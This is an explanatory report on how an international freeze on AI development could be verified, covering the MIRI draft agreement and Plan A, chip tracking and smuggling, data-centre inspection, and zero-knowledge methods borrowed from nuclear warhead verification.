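# Surveillance to enforce a halt in AI development: verification, blind monitoring and public trust

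## What is a freeze on AI capabilities, and what would have to be watched?

A capability freeze holds artificial intelligence at or below a set level of ability while people keep using existing systems. Governments could create one by agreeing to halt or pause AI development. Most advocates of a halt fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at everything, before anyone knows how to control it. Some also want time to prepare for mass unemployment, or worry about how much power superintelligence would give its owners.

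No agreement to freeze AI capabilities exists. If governments signed one, any party that secretly continued development would gain on those that had stopped, so each would want verification, meaning a justified basis for confidence that the others were keeping the rules. In practice, verification means watching people and machines. Which ones, and how closely, depends on what the agreement freezes, and that depends on how developers make AI more capable.

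### Where AI progress comes from

A modern AI model uses a huge set of numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. It usually starts with pre-training on a vast amount of text and other data, followed by post-training, which adapts the model to particular tasks. Inference is running the finished model, for instance when somebody asks a chatbot a question. A freeze mainly restricts training, so existing services could stay open.

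Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps the computers perform. FLOP per second measures speed. Engineers usually compare chip speeds with that of the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

Developers improve AI models by using more chips, finding better algorithms and choosing better data, and each can partly substitute for the others. A company barred from buying more chips can look for a training method that gets more out of every operation, and some of these methods bring large gains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language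 models, cut the operations needed for a given result about sevenfold. A ban on new algorithms with no limit on chips would also fail, because training with the old algorithm on ten times the hardware produces a stronger model. A company held to the same chips and algorithm could still improve its model by choosing its training text more carefully.

Even under a complete ban on training, developers could make AI more capable by giving existing reasoning models more computation per question. These models, beginning with OpenAI's o-series, work through a problem at length before they answer, and more computation improves their results without changing their weights.

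Computing power is the easiest of these inputs for outsiders to count, because an algorithm can be kept in a researcher's head and a data set on a few disks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives two reasons to start with computing power: it is technically feasible for inspectors to measure, and only a small number of companies have enough of it to matter. Both of the current detailed proposals therefore begin with chips, though they treat them very differently.

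### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. In their November 2025 draft, they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states in a halt that might last decades. They would prefer to cap ability itself, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they cap FLOP as the best available proxy.

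The draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it beforehand, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to consent in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Models that predate the agreement would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. Many of these models took more than 10^24 FLOP to build, and many have public weights that governments cannot withdraw, but governments can still stop people from making large improvements to them.

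A companion rule would require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a declared and monitored facility. To prevent evasion by splitting one big cluster into several small ones, chips would count as a single cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast links, or work jointly on the same job.

Some arithmetic shows how the two rules fit. Take 16 H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second each, and suppose that in real use they reach 40% of that speed. Together they manage

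16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

Dividing 10^22 FLOP by that figure gives about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or about five years.

| Training run | Treatment under the draft | Time on 16 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring, approved techniques only | 18 days to five years |
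| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than five years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than six months |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chips' speed. Under either set of assumptions, somebody with the largest permitted private cluster could cross the lower threshold unnoticed within weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this. They want to make a hidden run at the upper threshold impractical, and such a run would have to stay hidden for two to five years.

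However, the protection comes entirely from the limit on cluster size. At 40% utilisation, about 320 H100s would finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in ninety days, and at the 2025 price they would cost around $10 million. A state or a large company could easily afford that. The rule therefore works only if somebody detects clusters of a few hundred chips, which are tiny compared with a commercial data centre.

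Algorithms could still improve under limits on chips, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A technical body would classify this work as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general ability.

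An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee this, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately if delay endangered security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Members would start with export controls and sanctions against states that stayed outside the agreement or cheated, and could go as far as disrupting a project by other means. The authors suggest lifting the restrictions only when, among other things, alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) has a years-long record of success.

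For new models, the ceiling is tighter than a strict freeze, in which nothing would get more capable at all. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 ceiling, including the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, so a developer starting afresh could not legally repeat what others had done. The ceiling might safely be higher, since these models have caused no catastrophe. The proposal sets it low to leave a margin, on the grounds that nobody knows which scale is dangerous and that some algorithmic progress will probably get past the research ban.

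The draft MIRI agreement is looser than a strict freeze in other respects. People could keep training smaller models and modestly improving old ones, and the technical body could exempt whole fields such as self-driving cars. The draft also does not count better prompting, which changes no weights, as a restricted method of building frontier models. AI capabilities would still rise under the agreement, slowly if the research ban held and faster if it did not.

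### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, responds to the same fear with a different schedule. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The document uses a year-by-year story to recommend a course of action called Plan A. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without intervention and in 2040 under Plan A.

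In the Plan A scenario, according to an unofficial *Executive summary*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", meaning that companies publish their algorithms and methods but not the weights of their best models. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the next stage in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China cap AI capabilities and raise the cap at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop again, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and put those AIs to work on alignment.

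Plan A has a short freeze at the start and a longer one near the end, with a speed limit in between. The speed limit is generous. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described a "slowdown" in which the economy might double every year.

Alexander's main argument against a permanent halt is that treaties break. The START agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran, by Alexander's count, lasted barely two years. A long halt also gives a covert project, hidden from the verifier in breach of the agreement, more time to succeed with whatever chips it has kept back. If the deal is going to collapse anyway, the authors want the hard problems solved first.

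They concede that this depends on a guess. In passages that the *Executive summary* quotes, they say that a reader who expects the deal to hold and doubts that stronger AI helps much with safety should prefer a full shutdown, which they call Plan S. In a reply to readers of Mowshowitz (2026), *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, someone apparently writing for their team put the chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040 at around 50%.

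That number is a reason to hurry, but Plan A also has both countries building data centres while the deal lasts. If the deal then fails, they resume the race with far more computing power than before. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this the problem of dry tinder. To address it, Plan A would put the new data centres where the rival power can seize or destroy them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The arrangement is ingenious, and the case for Plan A over a plain shutdown depends heavily on it.

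The moving ceiling also makes a verifier's job harder. Anyone can check a FLOP count against a number in a treaty, but deciding whether a new training technique is too dangerous to allow takes judgement. The scenario leaves that decision to bargaining. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping yell at each other over a Chinese breakthrough until both agree to ban it. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a treaty ought to provide a procedure for such disputes. One of the scenario's authors replied that muddling through case by case, with all research in the open, would still be better than the present situation. That may be so, but inspectors need a written rule before they can verify compliance with it.

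The two plans also define cheating differently. A researcher breaks the rules of the MIRI draft by doing prohibited work, whereas Plan A allows much of the same work but forbids hiding it.

### Where the politics stood in late 2026

Calls to slow AI development had by then become common inside the industry, but most calls to stop it still came from outside. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The following July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made a more cautious request in a letter asking the American government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In August, Kokotajlo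 said in Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* that he found it very encouraging that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the letter.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower gains in AI capabilities and proposed regulation to achieve this. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described such agreement among the big laboratories as rare and noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

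Opponents had little in common. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, called Amodei the most annoying chief executive in the country. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation and agrees that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Others do not expect superintelligence soon, and Mowshowitz, who takes Plan A seriously without endorsing it, grants that they should oppose the plan outright.

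It is also unclear whether China would agree to a freeze. Plan A expects Beijing to accept a deal because China is losing in its story. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and says it is unclear whether the lead will grow. An author's reply concedes that if China caught up, it would have much less reason to sign, though the United States would then have more.

Nobody has come close to negotiating a freeze. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and Plan A gives its own proposal, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance.

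### The circles of surveillance

If governments did find the political will for a halt, verifiers would have to watch more than data centres. The further they extended their monitoring, the closer it would come to private life, and the stronger the charge would be that a halt would equip an authoritarian state.

Monitoring would focus mainly on chips, because a few companies design them, a few factories make them, and the largest data centres use too much electricity to hide. Researchers would also have to be watched, because new ideas would keep advancing AI capabilities even if hardware were limited.

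Personal computers matter only if the computation needed for a dangerous model keeps falling until ordinary machines can supply it. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is a large part of why they would restrict research instead.

The broadest monitoring would cover people's conversations with AI. When MIRI researchers wrote in 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by answering requests, so a verifier could concentrate on training and leave inference largely alone. A year later, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AIs were already writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although they had not fully automated the research. Once a permitted model can do prohibited research, somebody has to check what its users ask it to do. In its reply to Mowshowitz's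 readers, Plan A's team relies on inference monitoring to stop a covert project from using legal AIs to design illegal ones.

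## How would chips and data centres be found and inspected?

Each government in a freeze would declare how many AI chips it had and what it was using them for, and the others would have to check both parts of the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work the same way. A verifier must establish that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing, either in part of a known data centre or at a secret site. The search for undeclared chips has to come first, because good instruments in one data centre are of little use if the other side has a second, hidden one.

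Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate all the existing ones, and then move them all into data centres that each side can audit.

### Tracing new chips

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones. The two governments would order chip firms to ship only to licensed customers, and would station auditors in the factories. The order would cover the few firms that design the chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and the few that make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China.

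*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists factory inspections mainly as a way to establish how many chips a plant produces. An inspector can compare the silicon wafers going in with the chips coming out, but every wafer yields some defective chips, so the comparison can't show exactly how many usable ones the plant made. A manager could hide good chips by reporting them as defective. At a plant making five million chips a year, overstating the defect rate by one percentage point would hide about 50,000 of them. Inspectors would therefore also have to watch the plant destroy its rejects.

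After leaving the factory, a chip passes through server makers, distributors and cloud companies. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the licences and inspections needed to track chips to the way governments already track controlled drugs. American export controls are a less encouraging precedent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

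Investigators can document only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips through companies without credentials, as part of much larger contracts. Although $13.4 million is a small sum for the industry, it buys roughly 330 to 430 H100s, enough to reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling within ninety days.

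American officials have hidden location trackers in some AI chip shipments, though only in those already under investigation, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Exporters can also check a buyer against corporate filings. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* judges that this works well for screening customers before a sale but cannot show where the chips go afterwards.

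The smuggling figures are a somewhat unfair test of a treaty, because China never agreed to the export controls and has no duty to declare what its companies buy. Under a freeze, it would have promised to declare everything. But verification is meant to catch a government that breaks its promise, and that government could use the same smuggling routes.

### Finding the chips that already exist

To find chips sold before an agreement, investigators would start with sales and ownership records. Nvidia, TSMC and the server makers know roughly how many chips they shipped and to whom, and a law could require every owner above a certain size to report its holdings. Investigators would then look for differences between what sellers shipped and what owners reported. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly compares a state's own nuclear reports with inspection results, open sources and tips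 from other governments.

Electricity use gives an independent check on large sites. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that with its share of the servers and cooling. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs around 140 megawatts, enough for a small city, along with substations and cooling plant that satellites can photograph. However, a cluster of 320 H100s needs only about 450 kilowatts, which a small factory might use without attracting attention. Power use and satellite images are therefore suited to enforcing an agreement aimed at clusters of many thousands of chips, but would do little to enforce a limit of 16 chips.

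A chip could also report its own position. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares this with sending inspectors, who could start immediately but need access to the building. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 200 kilometres. A chip disconnected from the internet will not reply, but the missing reply would at least put it on a list of chips to look for.

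Inspectors would need the right to follow up such a list, including through challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to undeclared sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a precedent on paper, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would let inspectors visit a site after remote sensors detect a suspicious event. A guilty government could refuse entry, so Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal as a violation. States might also presume that a party that refuses is hiding something, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

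Finally, intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into networks without the other side's permission. This makes them useful from the first day of an agreement, but its other members would find it hard to check the agencies' reports.

### How much could stay hidden

In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. The plan's supplement on covert projects assumes that China starts diverting chips a year earlier, and that China carries out the diversion and the United States the plan's policies competently. Under those assumptions, the forecasters are 80% confident that China could hold back between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't account for the chance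 that somebody later detects the project.

The forecasters' percentages for hidden chips are so low because most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and Plan A predicts that customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others would lead investigators to nearly all the rest. Astral Codex Ten puts the total traced at 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden, slightly above the top of the forecasters' range.

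The figures are also consistent with each other. The scenario has around 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million, and the median is about 0.75% of the total. But the figures are judgements, and many members of the team had different intuitions while they were writing. The low end looks optimistic, because 200,000 is less than Epoch AI's lowest estimate of how many chips had already been smuggled into China by 2025. For the number to be that low, China would have to declare many of those chips, American investigators would have to find them, or the chips would have to wear out.

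What could someone do with 1.5 million H100-equivalents? At 40% utilisation they would perform

1.5 million × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

That is enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in about half an hour, and for one of 10^26 FLOP in two days. Even 200,000 would complete the larger run in about two weeks. The larger figure matters because, as the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic had just disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP. Another user replied that the strongest models could still have taken more. Even so, a covert project of the size expected under Plan A could reproduce much of the 2026 frontier within days, if it had the data and the algorithms and could link its chips together. It would have the algorithms, because Plan A would make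 everyone's research public.

Overtaking the open projects would be much harder for a covert project. Developers use a lot of computing power on experiments before a new model's final training run. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, and the median covert project would have one or two per cent of that computing power. Its chips might also last only about five years in heavy use, and it would struggle to replace them. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs.

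That decade depends on how fast algorithms improve. Some estimates put the human brain at about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100. If somebody found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, the hidden chips could in principle run more than a million human-level researchers. Plan A argues that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects, so it would slow algorithmic progress and get most of its gains from new data centres. The covert project's share of the world's computing power would then shrink every year. However, the new data centres would also leave more computing power available for rapid AI development if the deal collapsed.

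### How much checking is enough?

Whether 98.5% is good enough depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, a hidden remainder is tolerable because the work should be finished before a covert project catches up. The MIRI draft might have to last for decades, and the same remainder could break its ceiling within hours. Better instruments would shrink the remainder, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

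The nuclear powers ran into this problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion in the Soviet Union but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it had lowered its demand to seven visits a year. Nikita Khrushchev had offered two or three and regarded anything more as an opening for spies. They never agreed on a number, and in August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a narrower treaty. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside its territory. The treaty did not ban underground tests, which continued for decades.

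There was no strong technical case for either seven or three inspections a year. If a hundred unexplained tremors occurred in a year and inspectors visited some at random, seven visits would have a 7% chance of catching a single secret test, and three visits would have a 3% chance. If ten of the tremors were secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be about a half with seven visits and a quarter with three. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events. But we can't calculate whether a one-in-four chance of exposure will deter a government, or whether the extra safety is worth admitting more foreign inspectors to military areas.

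*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, accordingly uses its chapter on political options to discuss how certain a verifier must be. Baker and colleagues make a choice similar to the one made in 1963. They limit their framework to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, because use on that scale is large enough to detect and the limit leaves smaller users alone. An agreement based on this framework would be fairly easy to verify, but it would miss the clusters of a few hundred chips that could break the MIRI ceiling.

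### What inspectors could observe at a declared site

Once the two sides had found the chips, Plan A would move them into licensed data centres that it calls whitesites, and the MIRI draft would do much the same. Concentrating the chips gives inspectors fewer sites to monitor. They can record serial numbers, seal the racks and return later to recount the chips.

By counting, inspectors can confirm that the chips are still there, but they learn almost nothing about how the chips are used. They cannot tell by looking at a rack whether it is training a forbidden model or answering users' questions, so they need instruments to find out.

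Power meters give a rough indication of whether a data centre is training a model or running inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results, so the site's power draw tends to rise and fall in a rhythm. The power used for inference follows user demand. An operator could disguise the training pattern by running useless calculations during the pauses. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the operator declare every job and the verifier rerun a sample on computers it trusts. The verifier would also use the power readings to estimate the site's total work and check that the declared jobs add up to it.

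A data centre normally has a fast internal network, over which racks exchange updates during training, and a slower one that carries prompts and answers. Plan A proposes to remove the fast network and cap traffic on the slower one. Rough estimates suggest that a rack answering questions could work within a limit of 10 megabytes a second. At that speed, a training update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or more than a day, to leave the rack. Ordinary training sends such updates continually, so it would become impractically slow. This method is attractive because inspectors need to check only the cables and the speed limit, without seeing anyone's data.

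A determined cheat would use training methods designed for slow connections. The machines that trained one model, Covenant-72B, exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. If the same approach worked for a trillion-parameter model, each rack would compute for about five minutes and then transmit for about fifty. Training would be roughly ten times slower, which would inconvenience a cheat but not stop one. But Covenant-72B used only 20 copies of the model in parallel, and it is unclear whether the method would work across the thousands that a frontier data centre would need.

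Chips could also keep records of what they run. Some already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing, which shields a program and its data from the machine's owner. In principle, these features could produce a log that the owner cannot forge. But a chip's log is only as trustworthy as its manufacturer, and under an agreement between the United States and China, the manufacturer would often belong to the other side. Verifiers would have to scan sample chips and compare the circuits with the published design to rule out a hidden back door.

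A less demanding approach relies on company records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, suggest that each developer log every job it runs, with the chip-hours used, and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even when companies try to cheat. That may be accurate enough for a slowdown within one country. For a slowdown agreed between rival countries, an error of 6% across all declared data centres would be several times larger than Plan A's estimate of the total compute a government would hide outside them.

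### Which tools exist

Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to arrange the possible methods in six layers. Each layer, in its full form, could verify compliance on its own. They judge some layers to be closer to ready than others.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip runs | Basic versions are common; versions that could resist a state need new designs |
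| Network taps | Copy the traffic between chips and compare it with declared jobs | Some could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Measure power and similar signals, and compare them with declared jobs | Needs sensors, trusted computers for reruns and solutions to open technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a safe way to report violations | Ready to set up |
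| Interviews | Let inspectors question staff | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Collect evidence through agents, hacking and intercepts | Already in use |

The three layers in the lower half of the table are ready to use now because they need people rather than new machines. A later section explains how they would work. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these layers would be, since that depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal or how good at lying they are. The hardware could eventually give firmer evidence, but for now they expect that a determined state could get round it.

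Work on the hardware picked up in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system that the firm is building around a rack of Nvidia H200s. Network taps will record traffic so that other computers can rerun samples of it. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running racks of H100 servers as a test bed, where a government-funded team attacks the equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be better evidence than a company's own demonstration.

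Plan A would periodically erase a rack's memory to stop anyone from gradually building an illicit model there, and the owner would have to prove that the erasure was complete. In Amodo's initial test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. One of the plan's designers replied that keeping storage drives out of the racks might reduce the time to 43 minutes. But a rack is a very small part of a data centre, and nobody has yet verified a whole one. IFP, an American think tank, wants the government to coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre and to fund research through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation.

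The field is still small. About 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties that Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, called the first of its kind. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers came to a meeting on related methods in May 2026. Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants to groups developing the technology, estimated in July that it would take one to two years to get ready.

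### A halt before the tools are ready

If governments agreed to a halt before better verification tools existed, they would probably have to switch the data centres off. David (in Somerville) (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, though he stresses that he is not an expert. Inspectors and satellites can confirm that a site is off, and better tools would let governments turn it back on. The commentary in *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty that If Anyone Builds It published online to accompany a book by two MIRI researchers, also doubts that remote monitoring is secure enough today and expects verification to depend on people at the site.

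A data centre that has been switched off is about the easiest thing in this field to verify, and inspectors can do it without looking at any code or data. It draws almost no power, its idle cooling plant gives off little heat, and an inspector can check the main switch. The inspectors' remaining job is to make sure that nobody carries the chips away, which they can do with seals, guards and repeated counts.

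Switching off the chips would be enormously disruptive, because it would stop the chatbots, coding tools and scientific models that a freeze is supposed to spare. More than a billion people use AI, and companies have reorganised their work around it. Governments could reduce the disruption by leaving some data centres running under constant inspection, perhaps after removing their fast internal networks, and accepting a higher risk of cheating there. They would come under pressure to do so within days. An early halt would therefore be hard to sustain, though simple to check, and every month of preparation would shorten the time the machines had to stay off.

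## How can an inspector confirm compliance without seeing the data?

A running data centre is harder to check than one that is switched off, because inspectors can tell whether the work is legal only by looking at the data. That data includes unreleased models, company code and whatever millions of users have typed. No government would let a rival's inspectors read all of it, but inspectors who read none of it would have to take the other side's word that the work is legal.

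Blind verification can avoid this dilemma. The party under inspection, called the prover, shows the verifier that it has kept a rule while revealing as little else as possible. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be the prover at its own data centres and the verifier at the other's. Nuclear arms control has had the same problem for decades, and a group of researchers in that field has tested a solution on a small scale.

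### The warhead test

Treaties between the United States and Russia have limited deployed nuclear weapons, and inspectors can check these limits by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. To count warheads in storage, inspectors would have to confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead. An image made with neutrons could confirm this, but it would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

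The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that examines a warhead and displays only a green or a red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* why both sides find such an instrument hard to accept. The warhead's owner, or host, has to be sure that the instrument leaks nothing to the inspector, who has to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show green for a dummy. Because the instrument measures secret information, both sides have to trust its electronics, which are harder to check the more complex they are.

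Glaser and his co-authors proposed an inspection that never measures the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true and conveys nothing else. In their illustration, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If they all match, the tenth probably does too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number, but the marbles already in the buckets hide what that number was. If Alice had rigged one pair to disguise a difference, she would succeed only if Bob left that pair until last, a one-in-ten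 chance.

The warhead version appeared in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It uses bubble detectors, which contain tiny droplets that can turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay in place, so people can count them afterwards, and there are no electronics for anyone to tamper with. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection would work:

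1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine, perhaps one that the inspector chose from a deployed missile. They also agree on N, the number of bubbles that each detector should contain at the end.
2. In private, the host measures how many bubbles a neutron beam produces in each detector when a warhead of that type is in the way. Dense parts block more neutrons, so these counts amount to a picture of the warhead.
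3. The host preloads each detector with the difference. If the beam would add R bubbles, the host puts in N − R beforehand.
4. The host presents one set of preloaded detectors for each item, including the reference warhead. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which item.
5. The beam passes through each item into its detectors, and both sides count the bubbles. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about N.

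Suppose N is 1,200, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles at one position. The host preloads 700 bubbles there to bring the total to 1,200. A dummy with less metal at that position might add 650, for a total of 1,350. These counts vary randomly by about √1,200, or 35, so an excess of 150 is unlikely to be chance. If the warhead is real, the inspector finds about 1,200 bubbles at every position, the number both sides agreed on in advance. The random variation is also the same for every design, so the inspector can't learn the design from the counts or their variation.

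The random choice in step 4 defeats the obvious way to cheat. A host with a dummy could preload one set to match the dummy, but would then have to hope that the inspector put that set in front of it. With one reference warhead and one dummy, this works half the time. Over five rounds it works about 3% of the time, and Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence after five rounds at 95%. Philippe and colleagues also allow for tests that overlook a mismatch. With ten items and a test that misses one mismatch in ten, a cheating host's best chance of surviving a single round is

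1/10 + (0.1 × 9/10) = 0.19.

A host who cheats also risks exposing secrets, because the bubble counts are no longer uniform and their pattern contains information about the objects.

Philippe and colleagues tried the method on aluminium and steel cubes under a hood, with seven detectors and a beam from one direction. They tested one arrangement that matched the reference and four that did not. They could confirm the match without learning the layout, and could detect significant differences. Real warheads would need tests from several angles, and the two sides would first have to agree on a genuine warhead to use as the reference.

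The *Nature* paper suggests that the same approach could work for personal or confidential data. The most useful part for AI is that the prover fixes the evidence before the verifier chooses what to test. Other parts do not carry over. Two warheads of the same type should be identical, but a data centre does different work every second, so it has no reference to match. Somebody or something therefore has to examine the work and compare it with the rules.

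### Fingerprints of the traffic

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working draft by Cankaya, describes the most developed design for data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) specifies the design's main component, the Secure Gateway Device. The device sits on the cables between the AI chips and the outside world, so all prompts and answers pass through it.

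The device contains network taps, which copy the traffic without interrupting it. The simplest tap for an optical cable is two strands of glass fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. It contains no chip, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep records for regulators. Cankaya cites a Deutsche Börse system in Frankfurt that monitors the exchange's trading network with 60 devices.

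A processor then turns each batch of copied traffic into a hash, a short string of characters. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data. The verifier receives only the hashes. They serve as a cryptographic commitment, because the prover can no longer change the data without producing a mismatch. The prover stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.

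Most of the engineering is meant to stop either side from hiding messages in this process. The prover has reason to suspect the verifier's hashing processor, since it handles secrets and has a connection to the outside. A second glass splitter therefore gives the prover a copy of everything the processor sends, and the prover recalculates the hashes to check that the processor sent nothing else. The signal also passes through the prover's relay, which receives each hash and resends it on its own schedule, removing any message hidden in the timing or brightness of the light. A third splitter lets the verifier check that the relay hasn't altered the hashes.

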